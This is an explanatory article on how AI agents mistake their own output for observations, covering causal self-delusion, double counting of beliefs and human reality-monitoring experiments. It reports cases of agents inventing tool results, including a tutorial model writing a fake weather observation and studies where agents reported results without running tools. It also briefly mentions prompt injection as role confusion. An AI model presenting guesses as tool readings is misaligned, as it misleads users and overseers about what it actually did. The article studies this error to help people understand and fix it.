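# Telling self-generated content from observed content in AI agents

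## What does it mean for an agent to mistake its own output for an observation?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. Observed content reaches the agent from outside, as a sensor reading, a user's message or the result of a tool. An agent that plans, remembers and reasons also produces self-generated content, which includes imagined scenes, predictions, inferences, earlier answers and the actions it has taken. The agent mistakes its own output for an observation when it treats self-generated content as though it had come from outside.

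People also have to judge whether content came from their own minds or from the world, a task psychologists call reality monitoring. Marcia Johnson, who began studying it with Carol Raye, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that the work grew out of a worry about what keeps people from drifting into fabrication if they construct their memories rather than replay them. Source monitoring is the wider task of judging which of several sources a memory came from, such as which of two friends told a story.

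Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a unit of a course on building agents, shows a language model making this error. The model receives a description of one tool, which looks up the weather, and a fixed format to follow. It should write a thought, then an action that names the tool, and then receive an "observation" with the tool's result. When the user asks about the weather in London, the model writes a sensible thought and a request for the tool, but then it also writes the observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and repeats the figure as its final answer. No tool has run, and the course doesn't create a weather tool until a few lines later.

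Working agents also do this. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents reported results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. *AgentAM* (2026) describes a model for metal 3D printing that invented a "spatter index" with a confidence interval.

Suppose the London agent saves the note "London, 12°C". The next morning, the user asks whether yesterday was cold enough for a coat, and the agent replies that the weather service reported 12°C. The agent never consulted a weather service, but the note doesn't show that.

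### Wrong content and wrong source

The temperature may not have been 12°C. Even if it was, the figure is not a reading, which is an independent error.

| | It was 12°C in London | It was 4°C in London |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool returned 12°C, and the agent files it as a reading** | Right content, right source | Wrong content, right source |
| **The agent guessed 12°C, and files it as a reading** | Right content, wrong source | Wrong content, wrong source |

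An agent can correctly identify the source of a claim even when the claim itself is unreliable. The Hugging Face lesson later adds a stand-in weather tool that returns the same sentence, sunny with low temperatures, for any city. An agent that reports this as the tool's result is right about the source but still knows nothing about the actual weather in London.

The lucky guess is the more troublesome case because it would pass a check against the actual temperature. The agent would have written 12°C even if it had been 4°C, so the figure carries no information about that day's weather beyond what the model could have guessed anyway. Checking content against the facts therefore cannot establish where the content came from. The usual word for the London reply, which Hugging Face also uses, is "hallucination". It covers both getting the temperature wrong and presenting a guess as a reading.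 Using one word for both errors is unfortunate because a model that guessed better would still present guesses as readings just as often, even though it got fewer temperatures wrong.

The opposite mistake also happens, as when someone takes a friend's idea for their own. An externalising bias is a tendency to attribute self-generated content to the outside world. Neurologists use the term confabulation when patients produce false or misplaced memories, and often act on them, without intending to deceive. The London agent's note looks rather like confabulation from the outside, but whether the two have similar causes depends on how the patients' errors arise.

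### Perceived, predicted and imagined states

Some agents generate their own content by design. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. A robot can use one to simulate a movement before risking it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the mechanisms these models share, and its notation lets us state exactly how a state the agent perceives differs from one it generates.

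At each moment $t$ the agent has a running summary $h_t$ of its past states and actions. It may also have a new observation $x_t$, say a camera image. From these it draws a compact description of how things stand:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad\qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the agent samples from a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". The left formula gives a perceived state, which the agent estimates using the input. The right formula gives a predicted state, which the agent expects now, before the input arrives. The difference that matters here is that only the left formula includes $x_t$.

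An imagined state is one that the agent simulates but does not currently expect. To produce it, the agent starts from a real state, picks an action without performing it, updates $h$ as if it had, samples the next state from $p$, and repeats. The resulting sequence of states, generated by running the world model forward without new observations, is called a rollout. Oh reserves "trajectory" for sequences that come from interaction with the real environment. Predicted and imagined states both come from $p$, so the formula does not distinguish them. They differ in whether the agent expects them to occur. After pushing a cup, a robot predicts that the cup will be a little further to the left, and the next camera image will test that prediction. If the robot only considers pushing the cup off the table, it imagines shards on the floor, but no image will test that outcome unless it carries out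 the push.

A perceived state depends on both the input $x_t$ and $h_t$, the agent's own summary of the past. In thick fog, the image constrains the estimate very little, so most of the estimate rests on what the agent already expected. The difference in content between perception and prediction is therefore a matter of degree, but the procedural difference is binary because the agent either received an $x_t$ or did not.

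Storing content in memory does not change its origin, so a stored reading is still observed content and a stored guess is still self-generated. An agent's summary of ten readings is self-generated even if it is faithful, because the agent chose the words and could have got them wrong. Inferences are also self-generated. If a tool reports ice on the roads and the agent concludes that the temperature is below zero, only the ice is observed, even if the reasoning is sound.

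An agent generates its own commands, but it has to find out what effect they have on the world. Gurram tested cases where the command and the effect differ. After the model had written a request, the software changed one detail before running it, so a query about London could go out as a query about Manchester while the model's own text still named London. An agent that assumes an action happened because it issued the command has made a source error about its own behaviour.

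### What a language-model agent has to go on

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. The text it can read at a given moment is its context, which includes its own earlier output. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is also a single sequence of tokens, even though it looks like an exchange between two parties. Special markers called role tags structure the sequence by showing whether a stretch of text belongs to the system (standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself), the model's reasoning or a tool. According to the guide, if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue writing the user's message.

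The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the context to the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the output to the context under a shared identifier, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar loop in which the system also keeps, outside the context, a log of everything that happened.

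The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defines a message's role as a field that "specifies the source of each message", with "assistant" for text sampled from the model and "tool" for text generated by a program. The application sets the role, not the model. But the same document allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Developers also use prefill, text that someone else places in the model's own turn, for instance the first characters of an answer so that the model continues in the right format. The "assistant" role can therefore cover both on-policy text, which the model generated, and text written by a person or another model.

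In the London case, the model wrote its invented observation inside the assistant's turn, so the role tag was correct and only the word "Observation" was misleading. To fix this, Hugging Face has the software stop the model just before that word, run the tool and paste the real result into the assistant's turn. The word "Observation" is then accurate, but the role tag wrongly marks the tool's output as the model's.

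### Why imagination resembles perception

Why would anyone build an agent that could confuse the two kinds of content, or evolution produce one? Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, derive the problem in humans from what imagination is for. People imagine to find out what would happen if they did something, such as whether a couch would fit through a door or whether jelly made from tea would taste good. A useful answer has to draw on what they have learned from perception, such as how objects turn and how flavours combine. There are three ways to give imagination access to this knowledge.

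The brain could keep a separate system for imagining. Nobody with such a brain would ever confuse an imagined couch with a real one, because the two would never occupy the same machinery. But the second system would need everything that perception has learned, including the connections that lead from one state to the next, and would use it all only for simulation. Dijkstra and colleagues consider this possible but very wasteful. (The copy would presumably also go out of date whenever perception learned something new.)

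A version that uses fewer resources copies only the representations that a particular simulation needs. But a representation alone is not enough to work out how a situation will develop. A photograph of a video game, for example, captures what is on the screen but not the rules that determine what happens next.

The remaining option is for imagination to reuse the perceptual system. This gives it the connections perception has already learned, and its predictions are as good as that knowledge allows. Brain imaging and single-cell recordings both indicate that people reactivate perceptual areas when they imagine. But activity in those areas no longer establishes whether something is there, so people need another way to tell an imagined tiger from a real one.

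A brain that reuses its perceptual system for imagination could use sensory detail to help tell imagined things from real ones, but detail is not a fully reliable sign. It would be reliable if imagination engaged only part of the system and produced bare spatial outlines, which are enough to judge whether the couch will fit. Dijkstra and colleagues give two reasons why imagination cannot always be this sparse. First, some tasks need the detail. After food poisoning, for example, it is more useful to avoid foods that look or taste closely similar than to avoid a whole category of food. Second, detail may appear even when no task requires it, as when a person imagines the couch as green. Richness is still some evidence that something is real, because imagery is generally fainter than perception, and people more often mistake an image for something real when they rate it as vivid. However, there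 is no obvious point at which an image becomes rich enough to pass for real.

Another possibility is that an extra signature accompanies one kind of activity and never the other. Dijkstra and colleagues examine one candidate, top-down control, the signal by which a person deliberately calls up an image. It is a natural choice because, as *Defining imagination* notes, imagery and perception share the visual cortex but differ in the direction and strength of the signal. However, top-down control does not reliably distinguish the two. Self-generated content can lack it, since images come to mind unbidden and dreams, according to *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception*, mostly lack voluntary control. Attention also exerts top-down control over perception, so the signature can accompany observed content too.

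The paper concludes that the brain must weigh several cues, including richness and controllability, and adjust the weighing to the task. It suggests that this happens in prefrontal circuits that may already separate real signals from neural noise. This is the least developed part of the paper, which does not specify how much each cue should count and presents the question as a programme for research. The paper's case against signatures shows only that top-down control is an unreliable signature, not that every possible signature would be. An engineer, unlike evolution, can also simply add one.

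Artificial agents need such a mark at least as much. In Dreamer, a family of world-model agents that Oh describes, training is designed to pull predicted states towards perceived ones, because a rollout is only useful if it resembles what would happen. Language models lack even the faintness that helps people, since an invented "12°C" consists of the same characters as a measured one.

### Inferring the source or labelling it

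One way for an agent to tell its own output from an observation is to infer the source from the content. It can check whether a memory is vivid, whether it took effort to produce, or whether a passage reads like something a weather service would send. This method works on content with no record of its origin, but it becomes less reliable as the agent's simulations become more realistic.

The other way is to label content at its origin. When the harness receives a tool's output, it can attach a provenance label, an explicit mark stored with the content that records its source. Role tags and entries in a log of tool calls are both labels of this kind. Labelling works even when a guess looks just like a reading, so the lucky guess of 12°C is as easy to label correctly as an unlucky one. But someone has to attach the right label, and the repaired London agent shows that this is easy to get wrong.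 The label also has to stay with the content as it is processed. Bolin mentions that when a conversation grew too long, an early version of Codex had the model write a summary and used that in place of the history. Readings and guesses then reached the next step together, in the model's own words. Finally, the agent has to use the label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that the language models it examined inferred a passage's role from its style rather than relying on its role tags.

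## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own output as evidence?

People who write "12°C" in a weather report have normally looked at a thermometer or a forecast. A language model trained on their text correctly learns that a written temperature is good evidence about the weather. The model goes wrong when it writes the temperature itself, as the London agent did, and then reads it back as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyze this error in *Shaking the foundations*. They say an agent suffers from self-delusion when it takes its own actions as evidence about the world. An action here is anything the agent produces, including a word.

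### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens, and $o$ what they find in it. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which leave out $\theta$ and show only which box the expert opened and that it contained a prize.

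When the model watches an expert choose, it starts by giving each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is in that box and predicts a prize with certainty. This inference is correct because the expert knew where the prize was.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

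$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2, although the real chance is one half. When a frog turns up, the model can't use this to correct its mistake, because it had given the event a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

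The arithmetic is correct, but the term $P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1) = 1$ describes the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was, while the model's choice was independent of $\theta$. In the expert's games, $\theta$ is a hidden common cause, or confounder, because it influences both which box the expert opens and what the box contains.

The do-operator, which comes from the theory of causality, expresses this difference. It marks a value that someone has set from outside, as opposed to one that arose in the usual way. $P(\theta \mid a)$ is the probability that the prize is in box 1 given that the expert opened box 1. $P(\theta \mid do(a))$ is the same probability when somebody opens box 1 regardless of where the prize is. To calculate it, one cuts the link from $\theta$ to $a$ and leaves every other link in place. The probability of opening box 1 is then some number $q$ that is the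 same for both arrangements, and it cancels:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = \frac{q \times \tfrac12}{q \times \tfrac12 + q \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The chance of success follows by averaging over the two arrangements:

$$P(o{=}\text{prize} \mid do(a{=}1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

If the agent finds a frog, it now concludes from that result, and not from its own choice, that the prize is in box 2. The brain may do something similar when it sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system.

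Some interventions do change beliefs about $\theta$. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. The player's action now determines where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues point out that working out what an intervention implies therefore requires knowing the causal structure. The model can't recover that structure from records of the expert's games, because they would look identical whether the prize was placed before or after the choice.

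*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives a less artificial example. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down when there may be ice, even if they can't see any. A self-driving car that learns from these drivers but doesn't receive the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road.

### Many actions in a row

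For an agent that acts repeatedly, Ortega and colleagues derive the rule that it should draw its next action from

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_t),\; o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

The agent should work out what the expert would do next from everything it has observed, without treating its own past actions as evidence about the hidden facts. Those actions still matter, because the meaning of an observation depends on the action that led to it. For example, finding a frog after opening box 1 means something different from finding one after opening box 2.

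One test of the rule used a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In one run, a model that conditioned on its own pulls chose arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 rarely paid. Only one of this model's three runs settled on the best arm, compared with all three runs in which the model treated its pulls as interventions.

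The model persists with an arm that fails because it counts its own pulls as evidence. The expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any particular other arm. A model that mistakes its own pull of arm 3 for the expert's therefore multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 6. If the arm then gives no reward, the model divides those odds by 3, so each failed pull doubles them. If the model instead treats its pull as an intervention, the factor of 6 disappears and a failure cuts the odds to a third.

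Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar problem for 2,000 steps under many settings, varying how often the expert makes mistakes and how noisy the feedback is. A small change in either could turn a learner that eventually matched the expert into one that pulled its first, random arm forever. They call this failure "latching", and note that earlier work on self-driving cars had found it with steering, braking and acceleration.

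A language model's actions and observations are both words. The hidden $\theta$ is whatever human writers know or intend that is missing from the model's context. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When it predicts the next word, its context includes the statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training text, such statements mostly came from people who had seen the title page, so the model continues as if the name had come from there.

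The error does no harm if there is no hidden common cause. If the expert relied only on things the model can also see, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The error also does little harm if the observations reveal the task. For example, a model with the title page in its context doesn't need to infer anything from its own guess. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the harm depends on how much of the evidence about $\theta$ comes from the world's responses and how much from the expert's choices. The delusion is worst when the expert is consistent and the world is noisy.

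### Counting one observation three times

In the prize-or-frog game, the agent gains confidence from evidence that never existed. An agent can also gain too much confidence from real evidence by counting it again each time it reads its own conclusion. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. It then makes one observation that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, and the agent writes "probably true". Later it reads this sentence and treats it as a fresh report of the same strength, so the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 0.90. If it makes the same mistake again, the odds reach 27 to 1, or about 0.96. The probability should still be 0.75, because the agent has made only one observation.

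Applied correctly, Bayes' rule avoids this error. New evidence should change the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, given the information the agent already has. Given the observation, the agent would have written "probably true" whether or not the claim was true, so those words should multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. An agent that saves its conclusions to long-term memory can repeat the mistake of counting them as new evidence indefinitely.

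### Tests on language models

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city. The model then chose again, with its first answer either visible or replaced with "xx". Some prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model. Across all conditions, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When there was no advice and the answer was hidden, its confidence matched that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner almost exactly.

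The model did more than copy the answer it was shown. In a variant where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the experimenters replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it changed the answer in 74.5% of cases. It also wasn't resistant to changing its mind in general, because when its own answer was hidden, it reacted to contrary advice more than twice as strongly as it should have under Bayes' rule.

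In another variant, which bears directly on the argument about interventions, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. The effect vanished, with Gemma changing its answer 31.3% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Gemma should have done the reverse, because another model's answer may reflect something Gemma doesn't know, while its own answer adds no evidence beyond the confidence it already had. Gemma did separate the two sources and gave the extra weight to itself, so this bias isn't quite the self-delusion in the boxes example, where the agent fails to separate its own choices from the expert's. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency.

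Double counting should also make an agent's beliefs drift in a predictable direction. A rational reasoner can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because it would already have made any change it could predict. The agent in the illustration drifts predictably from 0.75 towards 1. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models for such drift. A separate model rated how confident each one sounded at every step of its reasoning, and the researchers checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Instructions to think critically hardly reduced the drift. On forecasting questions, set-ups with stronger drift also gave less accurate predictions.

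This fits double counting but doesn't prove it. A model that starts cautiously and ends with a firm conclusion would produce the same pattern without treating its earlier output as evidence.

Experiments that alter a model's history give better evidence about the cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into their earlier answers. The more wrong totals a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. The hidden cause described above may here be the writer's competence. A transcript full of mistakes usually comes from a careless writer who will make more, so a model that treats the transcript as evidence about its author makes more mistakes too. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when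 every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

Reasoning does not fully protect models, however. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and told them to check it before trying again. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% correct to 18%, while GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%. The open models still lost substantial accuracy when told that the attempt was wrong. Most of the attempts came from other models, so this is largely an effect of bad text in general. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy also declined from round to round. Its accuracy rose when it instead made independent attempts and took a majority vote, which can correct mistakes in individual attempts in a way that rereading a single attempt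 cannot.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) comes closest to the random choice of a box. It took wrong answers at random from the options of multiple-choice questions and put them in the context, sometimes as the assistant's own earlier answers. Models tended to repeat them, and became more confident after seeing answers in context even when those answers were wrong.

### Training the error away

Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme with two signals. One, the factual signal, trains the agent to predict its observations. The less probability the agent gave to what it then observes, the larger its penalty. In the box game, the agent opens a box without knowing where the prize is and finds a frog half the time, so it learns that choosing a box doesn't guarantee that the prize is inside.

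The counterfactual signal concerns actions. The agent predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from this prediction. The expert, who can see $\theta$, then reveals what the right action would have been, and the agent's penalty depends on the probability it gave that action. But the game continues from the action the agent took. Its history therefore fills up with actions chosen without knowing $\theta$, and the best it can do is stop treating them as evidence about $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues prove that an agent with enough capacity ends up following the rule with the do-operator.

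The scheme needs a live expert rather than recordings, because once the agent picks an action the expert didn't, a recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Vuorio and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the agent explore the real environment. A second model learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, then adds that fact to the expert's recordings. This method needs access to the environment instead of a live expert, and that access may or may not be easier to get.

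Douglas and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, training the model further on its own games. They tested this on a padlock with fifteen switches. Most of the code never changed, but five positions were random in each game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. A small model learned from these experts that the lock opens whenever someone sets the last switches. It then played by itself, and the researchers relabelled the games in which the lock stayed shut as failures. Further training on these games reduced the model's overconfidence. The gap between its predicted and actual chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree). The share of locks it opened barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training didn't supply the code.

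They suggest that the usual ways of turning a language model into an assistant, which also train it on its own output, remove some self-delusion as a side effect. The Qwen3 result is consistent with this, since those models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But Sinha and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, which is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns.

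A current method resembles counterfactual teaching quite closely, although its designers don't present it that way. In on-policy self-distillation, a language model (the student) writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a copy of the model that can see the official solution (the teacher) indicates at each word what it would have written. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the student can learn at best the average of the teacher's advice over everything the student can't see. That average is exactly right in the box game, where the agent ought to be unsure, but it holds the student back in mathematics, where the student could in principle have worked out the answer. The method improved a model with 1.7 billion parameters by 3.05 points but one with 8 billion by only 0.14. Training almost entirely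 on attempts that had reached the right answer, where the teacher's extra knowledge matters little, brought gains of 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size.

### Forgotten reasons and written derivations

The rule seems too strict if taken literally, because it would mean that an agent can't learn anything about the world from its own past actions. Suppose an agent reads a road report on Monday and writes "take the southern road". By Friday the report has dropped out of its context and only the note remains. The agent can still infer something about the northern road from the note.

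The proof doesn't cover this case. The number $q$ cancelled because the agent had chosen its box without access to $\theta$, but on Monday the agent did have access to the state of the roads, through the report. The agents that Ortega and colleagues describe also keep all their observations. An agent that still had the report would learn nothing more from the note, but once the report is gone, the note is the only trace of it.

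So the weight of a note depends on two things, namely what lay behind it and how much of that the agent still has. If $n$ is the note and $m$ is everything else the agent now holds, the note should multiply the odds by

$$\frac{P(n \mid \text{claim true},\, m)}{P(n \mid \text{claim false},\, m)}.$$

For the invented example with the 3-to-1 observation, assuming that the agent writes "probably true" exactly when the observation points that way, this gives:

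| What lay behind the note | What the agent still has | Correct factor | Belief after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random guess | Only the note | 1 | 0.50 |
| The observation | The observation and the note | 1 | 0.75 |
| The observation | Only the note | 3 | 0.75 |

In a related suggestion about their own results, Kumaran and colleagues suggest the model may use a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. That would be sensible if the evidence were no longer available, but whatever Gemma knew about latitudes was still in its weights. Its confidence was also almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, so the extra confidence it showed when the answer was visible was unjustified.

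Written derivations raise a different difficulty. Bayes' rule assumes a reasoner who already sees everything that follows from what it knows, and no real agent does. Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 on paper learns that the product is 1,776 without receiving any new information from outside. Language models also gain a lot from written work. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, large models without written reasoning couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning, managed over a hundred, and GPT-5 managed more than two thousand. An agent that didn't learn from its own intermediate totals would lose this ability.

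But a derivation only establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. If a tool reports ice and is right nine times out of ten, inferring freezing temperatures from its report doesn't make the tool more reliable, however often the agent repeats the inference. Repeating the steps is still worthwhile because it may reveal a mistake in the reasoning, but it doesn't test the tool. The derivation also has to be correct to be useful. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts in the context generally improved performance, while wrong ones damaged it.

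The rule should therefore be narrower. An agent may use its own output to learn about evidence it no longer has, but it should count that evidence only once. It may also learn what its premises imply, as long as it doesn't become more confident in the premises. To apply this rule, the agent has to know how it came to write what it is reading, and a bare note such as "London, 12°C" doesn't show that.

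## How do people tell seeing from imagining and from expecting?

In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky, a student in Edward Titchener's psychology laboratory at Cornell, showed that people can look at a picture and believe they are imagining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, she asked people to stare at a point on a screen and visualise an object there, such as a tomato, a leaf or a banana. Without telling them, she projected a patch of colour of a suitable size and shape onto the back of the screen, just bright enough to see. None of them noticed it. One participant said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

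Psychologists call this the Perky effect. It is the reverse of an externalising bias, because Perky's participants attributed observed content to their own minds. Later experimenters found the effect less and less often, and eventually found the opposite. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, suspect that the number of trials explains the change. Perky's participants had no reason to expect a picture, but modern laboratories usually run many trials per person, and people start looking for a picture once they realise that one may appear. People who work out what an experiment is testing also tend to change their answers to what they think is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023).

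Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) note in *Perceptual reality monitoring* that even in the studies that found the effect, it occurred only when the picture was close to the threshold of visibility. When the picture is brighter, people correctly say that they are seeing something.

### Three models and one trial

Dijkstra and Fleming went back to surprising each person once, but they tested hundreds of people and compared three explicit models. In all three, $X$ is the strength of the signal from the screen and $V$ is the strength of the signal from imagination, and both vary randomly from moment to moment. The person judges that something is really there if a quantity $P$ exceeds a reality threshold $T$. The models differ in how they calculate $P$ (the versions here leave out a scaling factor).

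| Model | $P$ | Effect of imagining the same thing that is on the screen | Imagery of people who answer "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | $X$ | None | No more or less vivid |
| Explaining away | $X - V$ | Fewer "real" answers | Less vivid |
| Mixing | $X + V$ | More "real" answers | More vivid |

If the sources are separate, imagination and perception use different neurons, and they overlap in brain scans only because the scans average over thousands of cells. The explaining-away model accounts for Perky's result by proposing that people know what they intended to imagine, so they discount any input that matches it. In the mixing model, both signals feed a single total, and the person has no access to the parts. That total also determines how vivid imagery seems, so someone who unknowingly looks at a real picture while imagining should report unusually vivid imagery.

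In the experiment, people watched flickering noise on their own computers and imagined stripes that tilted left or right. After each trial they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were just detectable. The real stripes matched the imagined tilt for some participants and were perpendicular to it for the others. The researchers waited until after this trial to ask whether there had been stripes on the screen.

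Of the 272 people in the analysis, 41% judged the stripes to be real when they matched the imagined ones, compared with 25% when they didn't. In the matching group, people who answered "real" had just rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who answered "imagined". Both results fit the mixing model and are in the opposite direction to what the explaining-away model predicts.

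The gap between 41% and 25% may be somewhat too large because the researchers left out 36 people who reported stripes with the wrong tilt. People in the non-matching group were imagining the wrong tilt, so leaving out those who reported it probably lowered that group's figure. But this doesn't support the rival models, because someone who reports the stripes they were imagining has also mistaken imagery for perception.

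A more serious worry is that participants who saw real stripes may have rated the vividness of those stripes instead of their imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore repeated the experiment with 339 people and never showed any stripes. Forty of them still reported seeing some, and these forty rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than the others did (2.80 against 2.29), a difference that can't have come from rating real stripes.

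One finding doesn't neatly fit a fixed threshold. In the first experiment's matching group, people who took the real stripes for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the nine earlier trials (2.48) than people who recognised the stripes as real (2.11). Dijkstra and Fleming count this as evidence that vivid imagery leads to confusion, but with a fixed threshold, vivid imagery should raise the total and make "real" more likely. Perhaps people compare a signal with what they are used to, which would fit the rise in vividness ratings from 2.11 to 3.12 among those who answered "real". However, the forty people who reported stripes on an empty screen showed no such rise, because their imagery had been vivid all along.

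### The threshold in numbers

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the total includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. (In the published model, each signal has its own noise and the threshold is 2.5.) Imagery of strength 1 or a faint stimulus of strength 1 crosses the threshold on its own only if the noise adds at least 1, which happens 16% of the time. With both present, the total averages 2, right at the threshold, so the person answers "real" half the time.

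| Share of "real" answers | Nothing on the screen | Faint stripes on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Not imagining stripes** | 2% | 16% |
| **Imagining the same stripes** | 16% | 50% |

With explaining away, the last figure would be 2%, because the two signals would cancel. With separate sources it would stay at 16%.

Imagining stripes therefore helps people detect real ones, but makes each report less reliable. If stripes appear on half the trials, a "real" answer is correct 87% of the time when the person isn't imagining stripes and 76% of the time when they are. In theory, the person could correct for this by raising the threshold from 2 to 3 whenever they are imagining, which would restore the figures in the top row exactly.

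People don't seem to keep what they imagine separate from what they see. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, had people look for faint stripes while imagining them, and found that they became more likely to report stripes. This happened only when the imagined stripes matched the ones they were looking for, and it did not depend on whether they expected any. People who imagine stripes are usually also thinking that stripes might appear, so this result suggests that imagining has an effect separate from that of expecting.

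A person could still know that their imagery interferes and trust their reports less. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this with 102 people and then with another 111. After each answer, participants rated their confidence with a slider. Their confidence shifted along with their answers, as if they trusted the imagined part of the signal as much as the rest. If they had understood that imagining stripes affected their answers, they should have been less sure of "yes, there were stripes" on trials where they had been imagining them.

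At the end, the researchers also asked participants whether imagining had made them more likely to report stripes. Participants were somewhat aware that it had, but those who knew this were no better than the others at discounting their imagery on individual trials. This is what one would expect if the imagined and perceived signals had already merged before any judgement took place.

What people know about their situation can correct their beliefs without changing how real an experience seems. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome hallucinate because of sight loss, and generally know that what they see isn't there. Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming while the dream still feels real.

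### Does the brain use strength?

The threshold works only if imagery is usually weaker than perception, and the wiring of the visual system is a reason to expect this. Signals from the eye enter the middle layer of the primary visual cortex and travel up to higher areas that deal with whole objects. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming explain that imagery signals start in the higher areas and travel down to other layers of the primary visual cortex. These downward connections mostly adjust the firing of neurons that are already active and rarely make neurons fire without other input. Neurons in the higher areas also respond to larger parts of the visual field, so an image that starts there is less precise.

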